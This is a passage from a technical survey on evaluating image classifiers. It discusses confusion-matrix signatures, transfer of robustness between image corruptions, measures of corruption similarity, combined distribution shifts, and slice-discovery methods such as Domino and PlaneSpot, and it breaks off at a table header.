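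Training on distorted images moved the numbers in different directions. The paper's "distortion-trained" group of ResNet-50 networks was 8 points less accurate than people and had 1.8 times their curvature. Caglar and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the standard networks' results towards people's. The comparison covers only 35 conditions for this group and 81 for the standard networks, so the difference in conditions could explain some of the shift.

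Networks trained on a single distortion were 12 points more accurate than people, and networks trained on mixtures of distortions were 18 points more accurate. Their slopes didn't differ significantly from people's, but their curvature was about 30% lower. The paper's discussion describes this curvature as elevated, which contradicts its results. It also treats the difference in curvature as evidence that training can improve accuracy while making a network less like a person. But more accurate systems had lower curvature throughout the study, so the networks' higher accuracy could account for much of the difference.

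Caglar and colleagues also tested ten untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The networks were right on 6.2% of images, which is chance level, and eight of the ten gave every image the same answer. On a scale that adjusts for the range of costs, their average area was 0.293, compared with 0.283 for people. A large area therefore doesn't show that a system recognises anything, since it can result from which class an untrained network happens to choose.

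### What remains after accounting for accuracy

Severe distortion lowers accuracy and changes all three signatures at the same time, so any two of these quantities will tend to move together. A signature is interesting only if it carries information that accuracy doesn't. The two papers test this for several claims, with mixed results:

| Claimed link | Before accounting for accuracy | Afterwards |
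|---|---|---|
| Signatures and the distances between classes inside a network | Area 0.98, slope 0.64, curvature −0.73 | Area 0.41, others near zero |
| Signatures and how suddenly accuracy falls | Area −0.41, curvature 0.38, slope −0.34 | Area remains; curvature is uncertain; slope disappears |
| Lopsided confusions and signatures, in distortion-trained networks | Area −0.73, slope −0.57, curvature 0.72 | Only area remains, with its sign reversed |

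To analyse the networks' internals, Caglar and colleagues averaged each network's activations over all the images of a class, then measured the distance between the averages for every pair of classes. Networks with a large area tended to keep their classes further apart, even after the effect of accuracy was removed. In the supplementary table, this correlation is 0.16 for the earliest layer they measured and between 0.39 and 0.47 for all the later ones. The link therefore starts much earlier than they claim in the text, where they write that it appears only in the last layers.

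They tested the inferred costs against the same distances, and the result was much weaker. If costs reflect how a network represents classes, high-cost mix-ups should involve classes that lie far apart. The correlation was positive in all 15 networks tested, but its median rose only from 0.040 in the early layers to 0.087 at the output. A correlation of 0.087 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. The inferred costs therefore predict very poorly which classes a particular network represents as similar.

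Sudden falls in accuracy matter more to a tester. Caglar and colleagues measured how far each system's accuracy departed from a straight line as severity increased. Overall, systems with a larger area declined more smoothly. But after the researchers removed the part of the area that accuracy explains, a larger area went with a smoother decline under noise, blur and scrambling, and a more abrupt one under reduced contrast and phase noise.

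Curvature also reversed direction between these groups of changes. The signatures came from the same confusion matrices as the accuracies, so they describe a drop in accuracy that the tester has already measured.

The two papers disagree about lopsided confusions. The latest version of the March paper states that the concentration of a network's errors predicts area and curvature "above and beyond accuracy", and cites the April paper as evidence. But in the latest version of the April paper, Caglar and colleagues conclude that accuracy largely explains these links. After they accounted for accuracy, they found no significant link between lopsidedness and curvature in any group of systems. Lopsidedness was still significantly linked to slope in the networks trained on a single distortion, but that link disappeared when the researchers narrowed the range of λ.

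The link between lopsidedness and area remained only in the distortion-trained networks and, in the second data set, the BagNets. In both groups, greater lopsidedness was associated with a larger area at a given accuracy. The raw correlation for the distortion-trained networks ran in the opposite direction. The April analysis is better evidence because it tests the claim directly and accounts for many networks being shown the same images. It doesn't rule out an effect in the other groups, since most groups had at most 81 matrices, compared with 1,182 for the distortion-trained networks.

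### Simulated confusions

Real systems differ in many ways at once, so Caglar and colleagues also simulated confusions from their own cost tables. One kind of table had weak one-way biases spread over many pairs of classes, and the other had strong one-way errors into a few sink classes. They varied the strength of the asymmetry, λ and the number of trials per class across 1,800 runs.

With the effect of accuracy removed, more asymmetry enlarged the area when the asymmetry was broad and weak, and shrank it when the asymmetry took the form of sinks, in all 15 combinations of λ and trial number. The total amount of asymmetry explained the remaining differences in area in only three of those combinations. How asymmetry is organised can therefore affect the area more than its total amount does.

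People have broad, weak asymmetries and networks have fewer, stronger ones, so the simulations offer a possible reason why their frontiers differ. But the simulations show only what follows from costs of a given shape. To apply the result to a real network, a tester must recover the network's costs from its confusions, and the method has a serious gap at this step.

Caglar and colleagues ran their method on the simulated confusions and compared the recovered costs with the true ones. For broad, weak asymmetry, the one-way part of the recovered costs correlated with the truth at up to 0.44. For sinks, the median correlation was about zero in every setting, and increasing the trials from 50 to 1,000 per class didn't help. Caglar and colleagues warn against interpreting the inferred costs as directional costs in systems with sinks.

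The formula may explain some of this failure. Adding the same amount to every cost in a row doesn't change the answers, because Z(x) cancels it. The confusions alone therefore can't show whether a class's costs are all high or all low, and a sink is largely a difference of this kind between one class and the rest. The method has to determine this through its penalty on the cost of right answers and its preference for symmetry.

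The measures of breadth and strength in people and networks don't have this problem, because they come straight from the confusion matrix.

### Making the matrix symmetric

Many analyses of similarity average the two directions of each confusion. Caglar and colleagues tested what this averaging discards. They took 27 matrices each from people, ResNet-152 and a network trained on one distortion, copied the numbers on one side of the diagonal onto the other, and traced the frontiers again. Curvature rose in about 90% of cases. It typically rose by a factor of 1.4 for the distortion-trained network, 1.7 for people and 3.9 for ResNet-152. The three fall in the same order when ranked by how strongly their errors concentrate in a few classes.

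They also shuffled the wrong answers within each row, which keeps accuracy and the number of errors per class the same but changes where the errors go. ResNet-152's curvature roughly doubled, while the other two systems' curvature fell slightly. So for ResNet-152, the curve depends on where the errors go as well as how many there are.

These results hold only for frontiers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on both axes. On the raw frontiers used in the rest of the study, the differences weren't significant (p-values between 0.16 and 0.50). The 27 matrices also came from different severities of just four changes, so they aren't independent samples. The test is a good reason not to make a matrix symmetric before analysing it, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

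### Using the summary in an error map

A tester should begin with the accuracy column and the raw matrices to find out which changes a model fails on. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) subtracted one system's confusion matrix from another's and showed, without inferring any costs, that networks not trained on distorted images tend to predict a single class at high distortion.

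The frontier method handles such conditions badly because, when nearly every image gets the same answer, the confusions contain too little information to determine the costs. Caglar and colleagues therefore removed 40 of the 1,650 matrices in the older data set, 24 of which had given an impossible positive slope. Removing them was reasonable for their study, but a tester would most want to see these failures.

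The signatures also contain no class names. If classes are equally common, a model that mistakes every other class for trucks has the same frontier as one that mistakes every other class for cats at the same rates. A tester therefore can't use the signatures to decide which class to inspect or what feature to change next. It may also be possible to estimate curvature without the frontier, since in the March data curvature correlated at −0.85 with a simpler measure of how evenly each class's costs were spread.

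Mutual information is much easier to calculate and sometimes distinguishes conditions that accuracy doesn't, such as Miller and Nicely's two bands of filtered speech. But it doesn't show how different the errors of models A and B are, since their values are close, at 0.33 and 0.37 bits.

Small tests also inflate it. With 16 classes, the standard correction is about 0.13 bits for 1,280 images but about 1 bit for 160, which is too large to trust. A tester with only 160 images per condition should leave the column out.

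Slope and curvature are most useful for comparing whole systems, provided that they have similar accuracy, similar numbers of trials and the same range of λ. A difference under those conditions, such as the one between CLIP and people, is a reason to search both sets of matrices for the confusions behind it.

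## Predicting the effect of changes that were not tested

If an error map covers blur, noise and contrast but not rain on the lens, a tester can predict the effect of rain only by assuming that it affects the model like something already in the map. Appearance is a poor guide to which changes have similar effects, because two changes that look alike to a person can affect a network in unrelated ways.

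### Training on one change and testing on another

In the 2018 experiments behind the 16-class benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues tested already trained networks. They also trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on images with a single kind of distortion, and tested every copy on all the other kinds. If training on one distortion also helps with another, the two probably make similar demands on a network.

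Each network easily beat people on the distortion it was trained on. The network trained on blur classified 92.6% of blurred images correctly, compared with 49.8% for people. With contrast cut to 5%, the network trained on that distortion scored 89.4% and people scored 47.6%.

The results for two kinds of noise were very different. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get 6.25%.

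| Training images | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Ordinary colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour photographs | 6.2 | 6.1 | 96.7 |
| Uniform noise only | 80.3 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 10.2 | 79.4 | 10.4 |
| Eight kinds, without uniform noise | 11.0 | 78.6 | 95.5 |
| Eight kinds, without salt-and-pepper noise | 71.5 | 13.6 | 95.9 |
| People | 45.6 | not measured | 88.5 |

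Training on either kind of noise barely helped with the other, although the two look similar to people. Some of this failure comes from narrow training, since the networks trained on one kind of noise did almost as badly on ordinary colour photographs. But the networks trained on eight kinds of image, including ordinary photographs, still scored only 11.0% and 13.6% on the noise left out of their training.

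A similar experiment gave nearly the opposite result. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used CIFAR-10-C, a public test set that applies 15 corruptions at five severities to small photographs. They left out one corruption at a time and trained on all the others at the same severity. For the 13 corruptions they could test this way, accuracy on the omitted corruption was between 85% and 95%. For impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, it was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network.

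The severity of the noise may explain much of the disagreement. Ordinary networks performed at chance on both types of noise that Geirhos and colleagues used, but correctly classified more than half of the CIFAR images with impulse noise. The CIFAR networks were also trained on several other types of noise, so their training data included noise more similar to the type left out.

*AR2* (2025), which used the same small photographs, also found that repairing a network for one corruption rarely made it less robust to others. When each repaired network was tested on the other corruptions, its robustness stayed the same or improved in 96.7% of cases. Six of the seven exceptions came from repairs for contrast and the seventh from a repair for fog.

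The tester therefore needs a way to measure which changes are related. Three candidate measures are the distance between the changes in a network's feature space, the frequencies they disturb, and the overlap in robustness between them.

### Distance between changes

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compare changes by their effect on a network's features, meaning its activations in the layer just before the answer. They describe a change t by how it moves these numbers on average:

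f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the list of features for image x, and t(x) is the changed image. Two changes are similar if they move the features by a similar amount in a similar direction.

Mintun and colleagues wanted to know which forms of data augmentation protect a network against which corruptions. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of images to the training data. They measured the minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption:

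minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

where a runs over alterations sampled from the scheme, c over samples of the corruption, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance.

For example, suppose there are only two features and a corruption moves them by (3, 4) on average. Three sampled alterations move them by (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−3, 0). Their distances from the corruption are 5, 1 and 7.2, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three alterations is (0, 1), which is 4.2 from the corruption.

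The minimum distance is a better measure than the distance between the averages because a network needs few examples of a change to learn it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of training images with impulse noise fell, the error stayed low until the share was nearly zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily, so it would have wrongly predicted a steady rise in errors.

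To test the measure more widely, they took nine basic alterations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and used each of the 512 possible combinations, including the empty set, as an augmentation scheme for CIFAR-10. For each scheme, they compared its distance to a corruption with the trained network's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

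Some matches would be hard to guess from the names of the alterations. Sideways shifts protected networks against motion blur, because overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like a blur. Solarising, which inverts bright pixels, brought a scheme closer to impulse noise.

The measure worked poorly for brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features may not represent a change in brightness well because it is a single statistic that varies widely between ordinary images. Distance also failed to predict how well AutoAugment, a widely used augmentation scheme, would do on fog.

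They then created a harder test of generalisation for networks with published augmentation schemes. They selected the ten corruptions, out of 30 new ones, that were furthest from those in ImageNet-C, the version of the benchmark for full-sized ImageNet photographs. They set the severities so that a network with standard training had about the same error on the old and new sets (58.1% and 57.7%).

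Every specialised augmentation scheme did worse on the new set, by between 0.7 and 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3% on the old corruptions and 56.6% on the new ones, and lost nearly all of its advantage over standard training. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set, so the new corruptions are unlikely to have simply been harder.

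A tester who doesn't know how a commercial model was trained can't calculate the distance between its training and an untested change, but can use a public network's features to compare that change with those already in the map. This is a weaker use of the method, because the correlations above link training alterations to test errors, not one test change to another. The features can also fail to reflect a similarity. For example, blue sample noise is one of the ten "distant" corruptions, but it is conceptually close to impulse noise, and all the augmentation schemes substantially reduced errors on it.

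### Sorting changes by frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual variation, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues sorted corruptions by the frequencies they disturb. Random noise has a much larger share of high frequencies than ordinary images do, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies.

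Their Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. The tester adds a single wave pattern to each image:

changed image = X + r · v · U(i, j)

where U(i, j) is the wave pattern with horizontal and vertical frequencies i and j, v is its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The network's error rate becomes the colour of the point (i, j) on a square plot, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

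This needs only inputs and answers, but many of them. A map of 63 by 63 points has 1,985 different patterns, since opposite points share the same pattern. With 1,000 images per pattern, the tester has to collect about two million answers. A coarser grid would be enough to separate low frequencies from high ones.

An ordinary network was sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Training with random noise made networks much less sensitive at high frequencies but slightly more sensitive at the lowest. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fits this pattern. Noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise and from 73% to 90% on pixelation, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast.

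Yin and colleagues also summarised each corruption C by the share of its energy at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖ H(C(X) − X) ‖² / ‖ C(X) − X ‖²

where C(X) − X is the difference that the corruption makes to the image, and H keeps only the fine detail in that difference. Networks biased towards low frequencies generally gained more on corruptions with a higher share.

Yin and colleagues made noise with the same frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. The network's accuracy on the densest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, and it did worse at every other severity too. The training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency wave patterns, as intended, but this did not carry over to fog, so the effect of training must depend on more than frequency.

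They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad variation, because natural images hold most of their information at low frequencies. Frequency is therefore a fair guide to the effect of noise and other changes to fine detail, but not to the effect of fog or lighting.

### Measuring overlap in robustness

The third approach measures directly whether robustness to one change brings robustness to another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained three copies of a network: one on clean images only, one on a mixture of clean images and images with corruption 1, and one on the same mixture with corruption 2. They calculated each copy's robustness R to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap between the corruptions is

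overlap = max { 0, ½ · [ (R₂ of copy 1 − R₂ of clean copy) / (R₂ of copy 2 − R₂ of clean copy) + (R₁ of copy 2 − R₁ of clean copy) / (R₁ of copy 1 − R₁ of clean copy) ] }

where R₁ and R₂ are robustness to corruptions 1 and 2. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one.

Suppose the clean copy has a robustness of 0.5 to noise and 0.6 to blur. Training on noise raises these to 0.9 and 0.7, and training on blur raises them to 0.6 and 0.9. Noise training then improves robustness to blur a third as much as blur training does (0.1 out of 0.3), and blur training improves robustness to noise a quarter as much as noise training does (0.1 out of 0.4). The overlap is 0.29.

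A tester should record both fractions, because averaging them can hide a lopsided relationship. If training on one corruption gave full protection against a second, but training on the second gave none against the first, the overlap would be 0.5.

In ImageNet-C, the different kinds of noise overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelation and image compression overlapped significantly. The pattern was very similar for two network designs. But two simple corruptions, replacing the edges of the image with a flat border and covering part of the image with a flat square, had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C.

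This predicted that networks built to do well on ImageNet-C would gain nothing on either the border or the square. Three of the four tested did worse on both than a standard ResNet-50. DeepAugment's error score, for example, was 22 points lower than the standard network's on noise, blur and pixelation, but 7 points higher with the border and 9 points higher with the square.

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same team, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, then grouped 40 corruptions into six families by their overlaps. Five are easy to name: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture that would probably split up if more corruptions were included.

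They checked the families on 21 other networks with various designs and training methods. For each pair of corruptions, they correlated the networks' accuracy losses. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.10 between them. This is the most relevant evidence for an error map, because it concerns finished networks and compares one test result with another.

A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation between networks unexplained. It also describes how networks rank rather than how accurate each one is. A model that tolerates defocus blur better than most networks will probably tolerate motion blur better than most too, but to estimate its accuracy on motion blur, the tester needs results from other networks on both blurs.

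Measuring overlap also takes a lot of computing time. The first study trained thirty networks, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. A tester can start from the published families and only needs to measure overlap for changes that don't clearly belong to any of them.

### Large pretrained models

All three methods were developed between 2019 and 2021 on networks much smaller than today's leading models. Those networks trained on little besides the benchmark's own images, whereas a large pretrained model's training data probably includes blurred, compressed and badly lit pictures. The families could well be different for such models.

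People who test these models often assume that the old families still apply. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) studied whether models that answer questions about images can judge their own uncertainty. It tested only one kind of noise, on the grounds that different noises have very similar effects. The 2018 results show that this isn't a safe general assumption, though it may hold for the benchmark's moderate noises.

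*SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP on 19 corruptions. Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4, so the two were similar but not interchangeable. Only these two corruptions had consistent effects across different versions of the image network. For the other 17, a map made for one version would be unreliable for another. The comparison covered only a few visual concepts.

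Extending a map to higher severities is also complicated because overall accuracy mixes two opposing effects. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated questions that models answered correctly on clean images from those they got wrong. As severity increased, the corruption did more damage to the first group, with blur the most harmful, but it also moved some of the wrong answers towards the right one. The study attributes the second effect to unstable predictions rather than real improvement. This effect can make the curve of overall accuracy look flatter than a curve for only the questions answered correctly on clean images.

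### Two changes at once

Real conditions often combine changes, as when a photograph taken in the dark is also blurred. Suppose a model gets 95% of ordinary photographs right, 60% of blurred ones and 80% of dark ones. If the harder change alone determines the result, the model should get about 60% of dark, blurred photographs right. If each change independently removes a share of the correct answers, accuracy should be 60% × 80% / 95%, or about 51%.

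The order of the changes also matters. Blurring an image after adding noise smooths away some of the noise, which doesn't happen if the blur comes first. The tester should apply the changes in the order they occur in use.

Early work on combinations of changes focused on training. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained networks on seven single corruptions and tested them on 160 combinations. Modular networks tended to do better than non-modular ones. Two models with the same results on single changes could therefore differ on combinations.

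In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. They controlled which image properties occurred together in training. In one example, the background colour indicates an object's shape during training but not in the test, and the test also contains object colours missing from the training data. Such combinations of shifts were usually harder than either shift alone. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones did little further harm.

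The methods Jeon and colleagues tested included large pretrained models such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. These models did well on simple data even when it was shifted, but much worse on complex real-world images. They also found that methods that improved results on one kind of shift tended to help with others. This is more hopeful than the results for noise, but it describes average differences between methods, not transfer between any two particular changes.

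*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that receive five frames of a simulated physical process, such as a spreading wave, and predict the next ten. The benchmark varies the time between frames and the complexity of the starting state on a five-by-five grid. The models trained on only three of the 25 combinations: short steps with simple starts, medium steps with moderately complex starts, and long steps with complex starts.

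Chu and colleagues divided each model's error in a cell of the grid by its average error in the three familiar cells. The table gives these ratios, averaged over eight physical processes and 20 model variants, for a training set with equal amounts of data from the three familiar cells.

| Test condition | Average growth in error |
|---|---|
| Familiar levels in an unfamiliar combination | 2.57 times |
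| Starting state outside the training range | 2.55 times |
| Time step outside the training range | 4.75 times |
| Both outside the training range | 4.75 times |

Joint shifts were among the worst conditions, but on average they were no worse than a shift in the time step alone. Multiplying the two separate effects would have predicted growth of about 12 times. As in Jeon and colleagues' study, the harder change mostly determined the combined effect.

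The averages depend heavily on a few processes. For waves, error grew about ninefold when the time step was outside the training range, whatever the starting state. The median growth was only 1.9 times with an unfamiliar time step, 1.3 with an unfamiliar starting state and 1.6 with both. Dividing by the error in familiar cells also produces large ratios when that error is tiny. The average raw error was 0.225 in familiar cells, 0.428 with an unfamiliar time step and 0.419 with both changes, so changing the starting state as well as the time step again added no error.

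However, the single shifts were not entirely separate, because changing one level also created a combination that the models had not trained on. Combining familiar levels in unfamiliar ways more than doubled the average relative error. A tester who checked every time step and starting state, but only in familiar combinations, would have missed this increase.

Averages can also hide failures that occur only when changes are combined, such as the one with the enlarged orange in front of the mountain scene. The tester should therefore treat the accuracy under the harder change as an optimistic estimate for the combination, and measure any pair for which a wrong estimate would have serious consequences.

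### How far to extend a map

A tester can reasonably use one change's row of the map to predict the effect of another if both changes belong to the same measured family, the severity is within the tested range, and the model is the same. The prediction still needs to be checked. The correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.10 between them support the first condition, and the two kinds of noise show why families have to be defined by measurements rather than appearance. If the new change doesn't belong to any measured family, its row should stay empty.

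The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. In the physics benchmark, time steps outside the training range hurt performance, but starting states outside it were no worse than an unfamiliar combination. The benchmark also measured distance from the training data, while a tester usually knows only which severities the map covers. The evidence for making a new map for each model comes mainly from CLIP, where the effect of most corruptions varied between versions.

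Checking a prediction takes less testing than filling in a whole row. With 100 images at one moderate severity, the tester can estimate accuracy to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show that a prediction of 85% is wrong when the true accuracy is 50%. The tester needs many errors to check whether they go to the predicted wrong classes.

The tester can also use the map itself to check how well this works for a particular model. Mintun and colleagues note that a benchmark with 15 corruptions is a very small sample of possible corruptions, and recommend holding back some dissimilar ones for a final test. Similarly, a tester can hide one row, predict it from the rest and compare the prediction with the recorded result. Hiding only defocus blur tests how well the map predicts a change similar to those still in it, since the other blurs remain. To estimate the error for an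 unfamiliar change, the tester has to hide all the blurs.

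## Finding failing groups of inputs that nobody listed

Every row of an error map starts with a change that the tester thought of. But a model may also fail on groups of ordinary inputs that nobody thought to test separately, such as white cats on grass. To find these groups, the tester can collect the model's errors and look for a property that many of the failing inputs share. Researchers call such a group a slice, and they call the search slice discovery.

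The model must do worse on a slice than on other inputs by some chosen margin, and a person must be able to describe what the slice's members have in common. A random sample of errors meets only the first condition. The search also needs inputs that the model didn't train on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors that remain there provide little evidence of how the networks generalise.

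When the data come as a table, a program can search for failing groups using the values in its columns. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) searched census records this way and returned groups such as married people. Photographs have no columns, so a method for photographs must also find the properties that define the groups.

### Domino step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs only labelled inputs and the model's answers to them, as an error map does.

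Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, which also embeds phrases, so a picture of a cat on grass lies near the words "a cat on grass". Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers to save time.

It then sorts the images into clusters with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. The fit of an image to cluster j is

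fit(j) = P(j) · P(z | j) · [ P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j) ]^γ

Here z is the image's embedding, y is its label and ŷ is the model's answer. P(j) is the size of cluster j, P(z | j) is a bell curve around the cluster's centre, and the last two terms are the shares of that label and that answer within the cluster. Fitting alternates between assigning images to clusters and updating the clusters, to maximise the sum over all images of log Σⱼ fit(j). Because the fit depends on labels and answers as well as appearance, a cluster tends to collect similar images with the same kind of error.

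The setting γ controls how much labels and answers count in forming the clusters. Suppose the model answers "truck" for an image of a cat, and "truck" makes up 90% of the answers in one cluster and 30% in another. With γ = 1, the model's answer favours the first cluster by a factor of 3. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 3^10, or about 59,000, so the image will join the second cluster only if its appearance fits there far better. A high γ therefore gives clusters full of errors that may have little in common, while a low γ gives clusters of similar-looking images that may contain few errors.

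Domino starts its clusters from the cells of the confusion matrix. It fits 25 clusters, which is at least six for each of the four cells in a two-class task. A 16-class matrix has 256 cells, too many for 25 clusters to cover, so a tester with that many classes should run the method on one class at a time.

Next, Domino ranks the clusters by how far the mix of answers differs from the mix of labels, adding up the absolute differences over all classes. A cluster of cats that the model always classifies as "truck" scores 2, the maximum. But a cluster with equal numbers of cats classified as "dog" and dogs classified as "cat" would score 0, although every answer in it is wrong. Starting the clustering from the confusion matrix makes such mixed clusters less likely.

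To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then picks, from a list of thousands, the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. If the class is "cat", the subtraction removes what all cats share and leaves what distinguishes the cats in this cluster. Domino always returns a phrase, even if none on the list fits well.

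These settings affect the results considerably. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Domino found 48% of planted failures with γ = 5, 72% with γ = 10 and 60% with γ = 20. A tester who doesn't know the failures in advance can't tune γ this way. The number of slices matters too, and according to *CB-SLICE* (2026), people often choose it by rule of thumb.

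### Recovering planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a data set and a trained network, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted failures by making one subtype of a class rare, giving one subtype wrong labels, or making a class occur together with an unrelated property, such as birds with sky. They counted a combination only if the network was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the affected group.

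Domino identified the planted group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. The identification score counts how many of the ten images that best fit a cluster belong to the planted group. It uses the cluster that matches the group best, which a tester who didn't already know the group couldn't choose. For photographs, Domino's first phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the failure had been planted.

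Failures planted by correlation made up 706 of the 1,235 cases. For these failures in photographs, a much simpler method, treating each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice, did better than Domino's clustering. If a network answers "bird" whenever a photograph shows sky, most of its false "bird" answers will be for photographs of sky without birds, and they all fall in one cell. This is a reason to look through the images in the largest error cells before trying anything more complicated. For rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, however, Domino's clustering was about twice as precise as the next best method.

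Trained networks can also have failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one of those. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by using simple synthetic images of coloured shapes. They trained networks to detect squares, but gave wrong labels to every training image with a particular combination of features, such as a striped orange square with text on a noisy background. The networks were right on about 99% of other images and almost none of these, so the researchers knew every group of images the networks failed on.

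Plumb and colleagues counted a failure as discovered if a method returned groups that each lay at least 80% inside the failing set and together covered at least 80% of it. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for real photographs.

| Method | Failures found, synthetic images | Failures found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
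| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced in the same paper, reduces the tested network's activations to two dimensions and then clusters them, so it needs access to the network's internals.

Every method found a smaller share of a network's failures when the network had several, often because the method merged two failures into one group. Most methods also had more trouble with narrowly defined failures. On the synthetic images, only 2% to 9% of the returned groups were false discoveries. Nobody can calculate this figure for the real photographs, because a group that matches no planted failure may be a real one.

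The planted failures were also unusually severe. When Plumb and colleagues left a group out of the training data instead of mislabelling it, none of 50 networks learned the intended failure. Natural failures are probably milder and harder to find.

### One direction of failure

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction in CLIP's embedding space instead of clusters. For each class, they train a linear classifier to separate the images that the network got right from those it got wrong. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it runs from easy images to hard ones. In one experiment on small photographs of cats, images at the hard end showed white cats on grass, and images at the easy end showed brown cats indoors.

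To name the direction, Jain and colleagues compare a specific caption c with a general one r, such as "a photo of a cat". They calculate

caption score = w · (c − r) / ‖ c − r ‖

where w is the direction and c and r are the captions' embeddings. The captions with the most extreme scores describe the hardest and easiest images.

This method also measures how consistent the failure is. If the linear classifier can't predict errors on images it hasn't seen, the errors in that class don't follow one simple pattern. Jain and colleagues tested this on a network that sorted faces into "old" and "young", after training it on data with too many older men and younger women. The strength of the imbalance in the training data correlated closely with the linear classifier's accuracy. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the linear classifier flagged as likely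 errors.

In another test, one of five subtypes was made rare in each of 20 classes, and the method ranked the right caption first for 80% of the classes. There were only five captions to choose from, so guessing would get 20%, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds beside Domino's 35% to 41%.

The method's main limitation is that it finds only the most prominent failure in each class. If a network fails on both white cats on grass and black cats at night, a single direction can't describe the two failures separately, but Domino can put them in different clusters.

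### Starting from descriptions

Domino and the method from Jain and colleagues both find a pattern in the errors first, then describe it in words. Several newer methods first use a language model to suggest properties, then check whether errors correlate with those properties.

*HiBug2* (2025) uses GPT to list attributes, such as background, and to tag each image with a value, such as grass. It then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. GPT mistags some images, but the paper argues that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random. However, if GPT tends to mistag the same blurred images that the tested model gets wrong, the wrong tags will be concentrated among that model's errors and could create a false slice.

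*GH-ESD* (2025) applies the idea to individual objects within images. A language model proposes reasons for failure, and a vision-language model scores how strongly each object matches each reason. A statistical test then checks whether errors rise steadily with the score. For a reason such as "partly hidden", the relationship between score and errors resembles a severity curve in an error map, and the test doesn't require a cut-off between hidden and visible objects.

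*CB-SLICE* instead explains failures through a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-readable concepts and then uses them to choose its answer. This bases the description of a failure on what that network computes. But the tester has to train such a network, so the approach is unsuitable for a finished commercial model.

*LADDER* (2024) reports more precise slices than earlier methods, especially for medical images. But *HiBug2* notes that slice discovery methods follow such different procedures that fair comparisons are difficult, so there is little basis for ranking the newer ones. Any method that starts from descriptions will also miss a failure that no person or model has described.

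### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is useful only if the person who looks at it draws the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer science students and a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where the network seemed to fail, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or random sampling of the network's errors.

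The researchers then collected images that matched each description, and found at least 15 for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
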